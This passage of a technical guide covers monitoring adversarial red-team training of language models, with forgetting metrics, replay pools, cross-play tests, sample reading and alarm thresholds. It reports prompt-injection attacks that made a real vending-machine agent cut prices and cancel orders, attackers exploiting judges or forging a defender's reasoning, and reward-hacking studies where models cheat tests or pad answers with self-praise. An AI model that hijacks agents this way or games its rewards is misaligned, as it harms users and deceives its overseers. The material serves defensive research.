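| Attack | ASR at *t*₀ | Lowest ASR since | ASR now | Change since *t*₀ | Rise from lowest |
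|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.37 |

Attack B has become more dangerous than it was at the start, even though *F* is −0.3, which looks like clear progress. The rise from the lowest point shows that B has returned and that the defender has also lost some resistance to C, though less than to B. Because an average can hide a rise in a single attack, developers should also log the share of attacks that have risen by more than a set amount, such as 0.2.

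The lowest value is sensitive to noise. If an attack always succeeds 30% of the time and developers sample five answers at each of four checks, there is a 52% chance that at least one check records no successes. The attack's success rate would then seem to have risen from 0. Developers can correct this by remeasuring the checkpoint with the lowest value, using new answers.

*DACE* reports a simpler measurement than *F*. For each of three steps, the team took 4,000 successful attacks saved around that step and replayed them against the final defender of the same run. The full system also trains its defender on a pool of old attacks, which one of the other runs left out.

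| Run | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 | ASR on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| No pool of old attacks | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| No diversity reward | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 15.0% |

The last two runs had almost the same ASR on WildJailbreak but differed under replay, where the defender trained without the pool was much weaker against old attacks than against recent ones. This is the paper's clearest case of forgetting. If the starting ASR was 1, however, *F* for this defender on step-100 attacks would be 0.245 − 1, or about −0.76, which would not count as forgetting under the paper's definition.

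These results are strong evidence that the pool helped with old attacks, but they may overstate how much. The full system's defender could train on the saved attacks repeatedly, so its 7.3% partly measures resistance to familiar prompts. Each run also replayed its own attacks, which may differ in difficulty from those of other runs. A fairer test would keep some old attacks out of every pool and test all the defenders on them.

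### Keeping old attacks in training

A pool of old attacks can also serve as a monitor, because the system has to test its contents again. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes a pool with two parts. If an attack earns too little reward, the system saves its seed so that the attacker can try again. If the defender earns too little, the system saves the attack itself. It chooses what to replay by this priority score:

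priority = (1 − *r*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r* is the latest reward for the item, *n* is how often the system has replayed it, *N* is the size of that part of the pool, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours items that still cause failures, and the second favours those the system has rarely replayed. After each replay, the system replaces the old reward with the new one and deletes the item if the new reward has reached a threshold.

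This pool is a poor record of forgetting because attacks are deleted once the defender resists them. If the defender resists an attack at step 60 and becomes vulnerable to it again at step 150, the attack is no longer in the pool to test this. A single safe answer can also remove an attack that still works. If any safe answer meets the threshold, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 70% chance of being deleted at its first replay.

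*DACE* is more cautious. It counts the successes *s* and failures *f* of each saved attack and estimates its danger as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). A new attack enters with one success and an estimate of 2/3. One safe answer lowers this to 1/2, still above the deletion threshold of 0.45, so deletion takes at least two safe answers. The counts shrink each round, which gives old evidence less weight and encourages new tests. The system can still delete an attack permanently, so developers should keep a separate fixed set of attacks for monitoring.

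In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, training without replay gave a higher attack success rate in all 24 combinations of base model and attack method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 2.0% with replay and 5.1% without it. Replay helped, but these results don't prove that it prevented forgetting, because practice on difficult attacks could improve the defender even if it had forgotten nothing.

### Training on fixed attacks

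A defender that trains only on a fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those attacks without becoming robust to others. Liu and colleagues found that models trained by self-play were substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on static attack data. A fixed set of attacks fills only one row of a cross-play table, so also testing saved defenders on attacks from a self-play run could expose a weakness before training ends.

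Wallace and colleagues found the same advantage for co-training on a different task. They trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test and revise its prompts, and an attacker that learned during the run. The defender trained with the learning attacker improved fastest and finished strongest on held-out tests.

In the same paper, attackers that trained alone against a fixed defender also did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Co-training with only one defender also often led to collapse, so the researchers added many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks that worked on each model against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.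 In this test, poor transfer of individual attacks is a good sign, as long as the attacker can still find new ones for each model.

### GPT-Red on new scenarios and targets

OpenAI tested its finished attacker, GPT-Red, well outside its training. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in messages or in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's July 2026 post *GPT-Red* reports a test on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

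Part of this lead may come from repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without attack training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still under those conditions, so its training also helped.

The other tests changed the target as well as the scenario. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It also attacked a coding agent in ten new data-theft scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red in the easier scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept finding attacks in the harder ones.

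Wallace and colleagues tested the defender, GPT-5.6, in a similar way. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with one dataset from each domain and the entire domain of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are sent in a message instead of hidden in other material. The tests use different kinds of attack, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the 0.05% failure rate is weak evidence of how the model would perform in unfamiliar domains. Smaller teams can use the same design by withholding a few subjects and attack styles from both the attacker and the defender during training.

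### How many matches to run

With *k* checkpoints and *n* seeds, a full table needs *k* × *n* attacks and *k*² × *n* answers. Ten checkpoints and 100 seeds would require 1,000 attacks and 10,000 answers, each with a verdict from the judge. A smaller set of matches can catch an attacker's decline and a defender's forgetting during the run:

| Match at each check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Current attacker against the original model | ASR falls below the untrained attacker's |
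| Current attacker against a model from another family | ASR falls below the untrained attacker's |
| Current defender against saved attacks from the untrained attacker | ASR rises from its lowest value |
| Current defender against saved attacks from earlier checkpoints | ASR rises from its lowest value |

With 100 prompts per match, each check needs 100 new attacks and 400 answers. The last two matches reuse saved attacks, so developers don't have to load the old attackers. Reusing attacks underestimates an attacker like GPT-Red, which revises its prompts after seeing the defender's answers, so developers would have to run such an attacker again against each new defender.

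One hundred prompts are enough to detect a decline as large as *MAGIC*'s, since a fall from 44% to 14% would have a 95% interval of about 18 to 42 points. But one hundred are too few to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the success of old attacks, so developers should use more saved attacks for the forgetting tests. If one of these matches suggests a problem, the full table can show whether the run is cycling and which checkpoint is still sound.

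## Human reading of samples

Perplexity, diversity scores, refusal rates and cross-play tables each measure something a developer chose in advance. A person who reads the exchanges can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a new way to trick the judge, a recurring phrase, an attack with nothing harmful in it, or a polite answer with no content. Reading is slow, so developers have to decide how many exchanges to read and which ones.

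### What readers have found

An early example is the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, it drew offensive replies from a chatbot more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for questions from an untrained model. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A program that lists common words would also have found this repetition, but reading the exchanges helps explain why the question worked. The chatbot tended to go along with questions about acting without consequences.

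Reading can also correct a misleading diversity score. Beutel and colleagues tested an existing method that rewards novelty. Its attacks had an embedding diversity of 0.08, four times that of an attacker rewarded only for success, but the team found them fairly uniform when reading them. Reading also made it clearer that the team's own attackers often ignored their assigned goals. A general moderation classifier counted 89% of one attacker's attempts as successes, but a judge that checked for the specific goal counted only 15%.

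Similarly, the entropy bonus in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) increased diversity, but people had to read the samples to find that the gain was mostly superficial. The paper prints twelve openings from each attacker, and the shared framing is already clear in those.

Reading samples can also expose attacks that exploit the judge. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it, in Chinese, to reply in Chinese. The grading code treated Chinese characters as a violation, so an ordinary reply counted as a successful attack. The team describes such ambiguous prompts as a common trick of its attackers, one of which specialized in them. They also had to reject attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate it, because the answer would give the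 user no new information.

The clearest example of an empty answer comes from outside red-team training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of them. The scores rose although the paragraph contained no useful information. A defender could exploit a helpfulness judge that favours particular phrases in the same way.

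### How many exchanges to read

Nobody can read a whole run. Tava's three runs produced 110,592 training attacks, which would take one person about 46 working weeks at a minute each. If a share *p* of all exchanges has a fault, the chance that *n* random exchanges include no example of it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a fault in 2% of exchanges, a sample of 50 misses it 36% of the time and a sample of 150 misses it 5% of the time. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example rises quickly as faults become rarer:

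| Share of exchanges with the fault | Random exchanges to read |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when a reader finds no faults in a sample. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) of about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. If a reader finds no faults in 150 exchanges, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, or about 2,200 of Tava's attacks.

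These figures hold only if the reader recognizes every fault. If a reader recognizes only 70% of them, the chance of missing a fault that occurs in 2% of exchanges, after reading 150 exchanges, rises from 5% to 12%.

A repeated trick takes far less reading to find. About eight of ten random questions from the 2022 attacker would have included the word "invisible". But a trick against the judge may be rare at first, and the attacker may be using it in a quarter of its attacks before a sample of ten exchanges is likely to reveal it.

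### Choosing the exchanges

A random sample shows how common each fault is, but most of it will be ordinary exchanges. Developers can add targeted samples from places where faults are more likely. This is one possible plan for each check:

| Part of the sample | Exchanges | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | How common each fault is |
| Highest attacker rewards | 10 | Harmless attacks that the judge counts as successes |
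| Highest defender rewards | 10 | Empty answers, or harmful ones that the judge passes |
| Disagreements between judges | 10 | Errors by either judge |
| Largest cluster of similar attacks | 10 | The phrase or framing that the attacks share |
| Refused harmless prompts | 10 | The subject or wording that triggers refusals |

The random exchanges should come from different seeds, because attacks on the same seed often resemble each other. With yes-or-no rewards, many exchanges tie for the highest score, so developers should choose randomly among those.

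Clustering similar samples reduces how much reviewers have to read. Perez and colleagues sorted about 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters and looked for what the questions in each had in common. It is also useful to look for nearly identical answers that received different verdicts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team doing this while training a coding model. The team also looked for suspicious solutions that had passed.

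Targeted samples overstate how common faults are. Suppose a run produces 10,000 exchanges and the judges disagree on 500 of them. A developer reads 50 disputed exchanges and finds 20 faults, then reads 50 of the others and finds one. That makes 21 faults in 100 exchanges, but the run's fault rate is not 21%, because disputed exchanges make up half of the sample and only 5% of the run. Weighting each group by its true size gives:

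0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from the single fault in the larger group, where the 95% interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Reweighting also requires knowing each exchange's chance of selection, which is hard to work out when the targeted groups overlap. It is simpler to estimate rates from the random part alone and use the rest to discover faults.

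Weighted sampling is reasonable when the aim is to test a judge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) made answers from the last third of training three times as likely to enter its human-read sample, to get a wider range of harm scores. If every step produced the same number of answers, late ones would make up about 60% of such a sample. To estimate an average for the whole run, each late answer should count a third as much as an earlier one.

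### The reading sheet

Readers should read the seed prompt, the attack and the answer, and write down their judgment before seeing any scores. Otherwise a high reward may persuade them that an empty answer is good. The example below is invented.

| Stage | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | Seed prompt | Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? |
| | Attack | A novelist asks which products a careless character should keep apart |
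| | Answer | Praises the question, stresses safety and advises reading the labels |
| Reader fills in | Does the attack ask for what the seed asked for? | Yes |
| | What trick does it use? | A fictional setting |
| | Is the answer harmful? | No |
| | Would it satisfy the person asking? | No, it names no products |
| | Is anything else odd? | The last three answers opened with the same praise |
| Shown last | Judge's labels and reward | Harmless, not a refusal, full reward |

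Readers should describe each attack's trick in their own words, because a fixed list of categories can hide a new trick. Tava used a program to match each successful attack to the closest of seven strategy descriptions. The program could choose "Other" but never did. The share of successes labelled as hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, rose from 14.4% early in training to 63.2% late in training. Tava, who collected no human labels, notes that the judge's preferences may have contributed to the shift. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether the fictional attacks produced harmful content or the judge wrongly counted dark stories as successes.

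The sheet should also hide the training step, since readers who expect faults late in a run may find more of them there. The three annotators in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* saw only the user's message and the answer, not the model, training step or judge's score. This precaution mattered because all three had co-written the paper.

A second reader catches some of the faults the first one missed. If each finds 70% of faults and they miss faults independently, together they find 91%. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. If one reader finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. They have found ten between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

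Readers should also discuss the exchanges they disagree on. If one reader calls an answer harmful because it discusses poison and the other accepts it because the facts are in any encyclopedia, the instructions need to specify which view to take.

### Cost, delay and exposure

Reading samples can take too long to save a short run. At a minute each, 50 exchanges take 50 minutes to read. In that time, a run as fast as that of Liu and colleagues would complete another 40 to 80 steps. Developers can pause at a few checkpoints, share the reading, or start with ten exchanges, which have a 95% chance of revealing any fault that affects at least 26% of the run's exchanges.

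Developers who read small samples may take longer to notice a fault. If a fault begins to affect 2% of exchanges and developers read 50 random ones every 20 steps, they have a 64% chance of seeing it at the next check. Their chance of having seen it reaches 95% after three checks, or up to 60 steps.

Samples on some subjects need expert readers. A reader without training in chemistry may not be able to tell a working recipe from a plausible but useless one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that people will need more knowledge to judge outputs correctly as models become more capable. OpenAI also warns that exposing a new jailbreak can help people misuse models, so access to the samples has to be limited. Tava kept the raw attacks and answers private, which reduces this risk but prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

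Reading samples can be distressing, because red-team samples may contain abuse, sexual content or detailed violence. Short sessions and the right to skip a subject help protect readers. If readers skip many exchanges on one subject and no one else reads them, faults in those exchanges will go unnoticed.

### Can a model do the reading?

A model can read far more samples than people can. Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to classify every attack saved at 15 training steps, spaced 20 apart. Whether a model can replace human readers depends partly on how often its labels match theirs.

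Labels agree closely on clear questions. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the model judge's labels. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 for harmful compliance and 0.91 for refusal. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers labelled each answer, and the reported kappa was 0.81 to 0.84 for safe and unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Agreement was lower on the paper's finer scoring scale.

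Other studies found less agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two models labelled 80 samples. The kappa between models and people was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers. People agreed with the models at least as well as with each other, so on this task a model was about as reliable as another human reader.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 outputs, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses raised it to 0.67. The paper takes this as a sign that many disagreements are borderline cases, but such a small increase is weak evidence.

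Agreement was lowest in *MHSafeEval* (2026), whose subject, mental health, requires expertise. Two mental health experts agreed with the model on 78% to 87% of samples, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The model flagged more than 91% of the answers that the experts called harmful, so many of the disagreements must have been answers that it flagged and an expert judged harmless. A model like this can help select answers for an expert to read, but a harm rate calculated from its labels would be unreliable.

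These scores may not carry over to a training run. The sample of 185 answers deliberately included extra unsafe ones, and kappa tends to be lower when harmful answers are rare, as they should be late in a healthy run. The title finding of *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is also a reason not to assume that good agreement on one kind of harm extends to another.

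More importantly, all these studies test whether a model gives the same answer as people to a question someone has already asked, not whether it would detect a fault nobody had described. A model reader may also share the training judge's weaknesses, in which case it would pass the same empty answers. Developers can test the model by asking it an open question, such as what is odd about an exchange, and including some exchanges with faults that people have already found. If it misses most of those faults, it is unlikely to detect new ones well.

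When agent transcripts are long, it is more practical for models to read them and people to check the findings than for people to read everything. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, used models to search every trial for attempts to cheat. People then checked each counted finding against the agent's commands, the task instructions and the grader. The team counted an attempt only if the commands showed its purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning is visible.

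As with a held-out judge, people also need to check a random sample of the exchanges that the model didn't flag. If they read 150 of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no faults, as many as 200 of the 10,000 could still be faulty.

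## Which signals catch which failures, and how early

Each signal measures only part of the training, so a run can look healthy on most of them while it is failing. In the table below, "early" means the signal should change while the failure is still spreading, "late" means it changes only once the failure is established, and "blind" means it can stay normal throughout. A dagger (†) marks a pair where the signal caught or missed the failure in a published red-teaming run. The other ratings are inferences from how the signals work. "Attack checks" are perplexity, faithfulness, and counts of attacker refusals and tied rewards.

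| Failure | Attack checks | Attack diversity | Benign refusal rate | Helpfulness reward | Judge disagreement | Cross-play | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack collapse | Blind: attacks stay readable | Early†: fewer tactics | Blind: measures the defender only | Blind†: stayed high | Blind: both judges can be right | Late†: attacks fail on other defenders | Early†: same trick recurs |
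| Unreadable attacks | Early†: perplexity jumps | Blind: random text looks varied | Blind: fixed test prompts | Blind: fixed test prompts | Blind: both judges pass the answers | Late: attacks fail everywhere | Early: obvious on sight |
| Attacks lose their seeds' intent | Early†: faithfulness falls | Late†: subjects cluster | Late: harmful prompts crowd out harmless ones | Late: follows refusals | Blind: harm verdicts can be right | Late: harmless attacks fail | Early†: attack doesn't match seed |
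| Attacker refuses or stalls | Early†: refusals and ties rise | Late: output repeats | Blind†: hardly changed | Blind: fixed test prompts | Blind: little harm to judge | Late: attacks fail everywhere | Early: refusals are plain |
| Defender refuses harmless requests | Blind: attacks look normal | Blind: attacks look normal | Early†: disguised prompts go first | Late†: missed disguised prompts | Blind: refusals are safe | Blind: refusing wins matches | Late: rare at first |
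| Useless answers without refusals | Blind: attacks look normal | Blind: attacks look normal | Blind†: compliance even rose | Early†: grades fall | Blind: answers are safe | Blind: answers are safe | Early: answers are empty |
| Judge exploitation | Blind: text can look normal | Late: trick has to spread | Blind: refusals may not change | Blind: judge inflates the score | Early: verdicts diverge | Blind: same judge scores matches | Late†: trick is rare at first |
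| Forgetting | Blind: current attacks only | Blind: current attacks only | Blind: harmless prompts only | Blind: harmless prompts only | Blind: current answers only | Early†: old attacks work again | Blind: current exchanges only |

Published runs support only 16 of the 56 ratings. Even for those, the timing is mostly inferred, because most papers tested models after training had finished.

Some failures have only one early signal. Developers would notice a rise in refusals late if they didn't track the benign refusal rate, and they might never notice forgetting without cross-play. Early detection is least certain for judge exploitation, because its only early signal comes from a held-out judge, and no published attacker-defender run has shown when such a judge would detect it.

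### Timing in attacker-defender runs

The best evidence of an early warning concerns attack collapse. In the *DACE* run without a diversity reward, the range of attacks had already narrowed by step 100 of 300. If we count the weak defender at the end as the failure, the warning came up to 200 steps earlier, though the defender could have become weak well before the final test.

Liu and colleagues tracked several signals throughout training. In their attacker-only run, the attack success rate stayed high while the attacks' faithfulness fell to about 60%, so the problem was visible in the faithfulness curve but not in the success rate.

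Cross-play dates a failure less precisely. The *MAGIC* attacker did better than an untrained attacker against outside models at step 150, but worse at step 300. A developer who tested only those checkpoints could have learned of the decline up to 150 steps after it began. Wen and colleagues, who built *MAGIC*, judged the attacker's progress partly by matches between attackers and defenders from the same run, because they consider diversity alone a poor measure of effectiveness. They also tested the attacker on outside defenders, the kind of test that revealed the decline.

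### Dating the start of judge exploitation

Reinforcement learning without an attacker has given more precise timing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in the reward. One judge produces the clean reward by grading each answer against a list of criteria. Another judge adds 0.5 if it finds a particular irrelevant feature, which gives the biased reward. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout.

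The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the biased reward in eight runs, four on following instructions and four on medical questions. In six runs, the model learned to exploit the flaw. In the other two, it did not discover the feature within the training time.

The onset of exploitation depends on two measurements:

- the reward gap, which is the average biased reward minus the average clean reward
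- the shortcut share, which is the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature

Onset is the first step at which both measurements, averaged over five neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds. The team tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). This gives 12 possible onsets for each run, and the team used the most common one as the reference.

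The reference onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. In the sharpest case, the 12 onset dates were at most 4 steps apart. In the most gradual case, where the model learned the fixed layout, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. A claimed lead time of 50 steps would mean little in that run, because the onset is uncertain by 142 steps.

To check that people could recognize the shortcuts, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four runs without seeing the training step, the reward or each other's labels. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90. This supports the labels more than the exact dates, because agreeing that an answer contains self-praise doesn't establish when self-praise took over.

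The team then tested whether automated detectors could find the onset from the training log without seeing the clean reward. Its own detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that chooses which steps to inspect and runs statistics on them. The team compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent run with different underlying models, and with a simple monitor that read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 fixed steps. The table shows how many steps each estimate fell before (−) or after (+) the reference onset.

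| Run and reference onset | RHDA | Claude Code, Sonnet | Claude Code, Opus | Claude Code, Haiku | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise (478) | +4 | −15 | −8 | +12 | −146 |
| Instructions, words (116) | +16 | +102 | +35 | +34 | +53 |
| Instructions, layout (301) | +82 | +136 | −180 | +30 | −18 |
| Medical, words (91) | −5 | +2 | +19 | +9 | Missed |
| Medical, blessing phrases (68) | +7 | 0 | +22 | +33 | Missed |
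| Medical, self-praise (460) | −6 | −14 | −10 | −302 | Missed |

RHDA's estimate was within 16 steps of the onset in five runs, and its estimate for the layout run still fell inside the range of possible onset dates. These errors don't measure how early a detector would warn a developer during training. Every detector had the log of a finished run, so it could compare early answers with late ones in which the shortcut was obvious, and a developer partway through training doesn't have those late answers yet. No detector in this test gave a measured warning before the onset.

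The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the team tested the detectors on the six runs with exploitation but not on the two without it. Some of the early estimates look like false alarms. Claude Code with Haiku placed the onset of medical self-praise 302 steps too early and flagged growing answer length. With Opus, it placed the onset of the layout exploit 180 steps too early and flagged Markdown formatting in general.

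Once exploitation began, it could spread quickly. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, the shortcut share reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. A developer who checked every 25 steps could have missed this whole rise. In the layout run, the share took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because the small model had trouble producing the layout. When the team directly asked for that layout, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

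Wang and colleagues also found a possible clue to how soon a shortcut will take over. For the first 60 steps, they compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

If 30% of successful answers contain the feature, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If 20% of unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 0.25, and the odds ratio is 1.7. Shortcuts with a higher ratio took over sooner. In the instruction runs, shortcuts with ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 had onsets at steps 116, 301 and 478. The medical runs followed the same order. This may be because a feature that tends to accompany good answers gets rewarded along with them.

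Teams training attackers and defenders could compute the same ratio for each attack tactic in the first training steps to see which tactic is most likely to crowd out the rest. Nobody has tested this, and six runs is a small sample. Teams would also need to know which feature to count.

The step numbers don't carry over to co-training. CHERRL's flaw and prompts stay the same throughout a run, so a shortcut that earns reward at step 100 still earns it at step 400. In co-training, the defender can learn to resist a trick and the attacker can switch to another, so a failure may fade or return. How fast a shortcut spreads is more relevant, because a shared reward flaw can reinforce itself in the same way there.

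### Repeated runs fail at different times

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives reasons for caution about using the timing of one failed run to predict when the next will fail. It records 325 training runs on programming problems where the model could earn full reward by cheating, for example by writing its own easy tests. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat.

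The rate of cheating before training did not determine how soon a model reached 50%. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to get there, and some that rarely cheated got there quickly. A low initial rate is therefore weak evidence that a run will stay healthy.

Onset also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. For each of eight training set-ups, the team made ten runs and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. One set-up had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached 50% and the team counted the last step as their onset. Without that set-up, the average error is 26.9%. For a median onset at step 150, that is about 40 steps, almost as long as a typical interval between checkpoints.

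Changes to the training also had large effects. Sampling more answers per prompt could make cheating start earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare trick. Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier cheating than many other orders did.

The team's simulator, SimHack, learned from ten runs of a smaller model and predicted the median onset for new set-ups with an average error of 11.3%. Four problem orders chosen with its help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. The simulator tracks the model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, so it would need substantial changes to handle an attacker that keeps rewriting the prompts.

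Researchers should repeat an attacker-defender training run before trusting a lead time. If a failure comes 20% later after a change in a single run, the change may not be the cause.

### One ASR curve, two invented runs

The figures below are invented and show two versions of a run in which the training attack success rate (ASR) falls from 40% to 3%. In the first, the defender has become robust. In the second, the attacker has collapsed onto a single trick, and the defender has learned to resist only that trick.

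| Reading | Version | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ASR | Both | 40% | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| Readable, faithful attacks | Both | 95% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Harmless requests refused | Both | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Effective number of tactics | Robust defender | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| | Collapsed attacker | 6 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Attacks with the most common trick, out of 20 read | Robust defender | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
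| | Collapsed attacker | 6 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| ASR of 200 saved attacks from the untrained attacker | Robust defender | 30% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| | Collapsed attacker | 30% | 26% | 27% | 28% |
| ASR of the current attacker on an outside model | Robust defender | 35% | 42% | 48% | 52% |
| | Collapsed attacker | 35% | 36% | 27% | 15% |

None of the readings distinguishes the two versions at step 50. The first three don't distinguish them at any later step either, because collapse doesn't affect the attacks' readability or the defender's refusals.

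Diversity distinguishes the collapsed version at step 100, when its effective number of tactics has halved. People reading a sample of the output also see the narrowing. If the true share of the common trick were still 30%, a sample of 20 would contain 12 or more examples of it only 0.5% of the time. These results justify a closer look but do not yet prove failure, because the narrowing may be temporary.

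The success rate of saved attacks distinguishes the collapsed version from the robust one at step 150. In the collapsed version, 27% of saved attacks still work, compared with only 9% of current attacks. If each rate comes from 200 attacks, the 95% interval for this 18-point difference is about 11 to 25 points. In the robust version, both rates are 9%. At step 100, the difference in the collapsed version was only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

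Testing the attacker against the outside model reveals a problem later than the other signals do. Suppose the untrained attacker succeeds against that model 30% of the time, and each test uses 100 prompts. The collapsed attacker's 27% success rate at step 150 is too close to 30% to show a decline, but its 15% at step 200 is clearly worse.

If the failure counts as established at step 150, the diversity alarm came 50 steps before it and the outside match came 50 steps after. A developer who watched only the training ASR would have finished the run believing it had worked.

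### Setting an alarm

An alarm needs a baseline of normal readings. For signals that should stay the same in a healthy run, such as refusals on fixed harmless prompts, developers can measure the original model and the first 20 steps. This baseline is fairly precise, since the average of 20 independent readings has a standard error of 0.22 times the standard deviation of one reading.

Attack measurements need a baseline that is updated during training, because a healthy attacker changes its style. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker began with simple prompts telling the defender to ignore its instructions, and much later learned to forge text that looked like the defender's private reasoning. An alarm based on the first 20 steps might flag this progress as a failure. Developers can instead compare attack perplexity with its values over the previous 50 steps, and keep the early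 baseline for faithfulness and other properties that should not change.

Single readings are noisy, so developers can average several. If the refusal rate in a training batch has a standard deviation of 4 points from step to step, the threshold for a single reading has to be 9.3 points above the baseline (2.33 standard deviations) to limit false alarms to 1% of checks. Averaging the last nine steps cuts the noise to a third, so the threshold can drop to 3.1 points above the baseline.

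The nine-step average lags four steps behind the latest reading when the refusal rate rises steadily, but it can still trigger the alarm earlier because its threshold is lower. If refusals rise by 0.2 points per step, the rate takes about 47 steps to climb 9.3 points, the threshold for a single reading. The average passes its own threshold after about 20 steps, including the lag. For a sudden jump of 20 points, a single reading would usually trigger the alarm at once and the average one step later. These figures assume independent readings. Errors from neighbouring steps are often related, in which case averaging helps less.

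A centred average, like the one in CHERRL, uses readings from two steps before and two steps after the step being assessed. That is fine for studying a finished run, but during training it would delay every alarm by two steps because it needs the later readings.

Checking ten signals 100 times each gives 1,000 checks, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms in a healthy run. Investigating each alarm for 20 minutes would take a developer more than three hours, which might be longer than the three hours or so needed for the run itself.

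Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 if the errors are independent, but to only about three if a false alarm has a 30% chance of repeating at the next check. It is safer to require agreement between signals that use different data, as CHERRL does with the reward gap and the shortcut share. The combined alarm must then wait for the slower signal, so someone should still investigate when only one signal raises an alarm.

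Developers can estimate their false-alarm rate by replaying the rules on logs from healthy runs, but they need quite a few logs. If five healthy runs produce no alarm, the rules could still raise false alarms in as many as 45% of healthy runs.

### What to log, and what to do about an alarm

The schedule below is a proposal for a run of a few hundred steps, with a checkpoint every 50. The first row uses text the run has already generated, so it adds little time. In a run as fast as those of Liu and colleagues, 25 steps take 15 to 30 minutes, which is long enough to read a few exchanges.

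| When | What to log |
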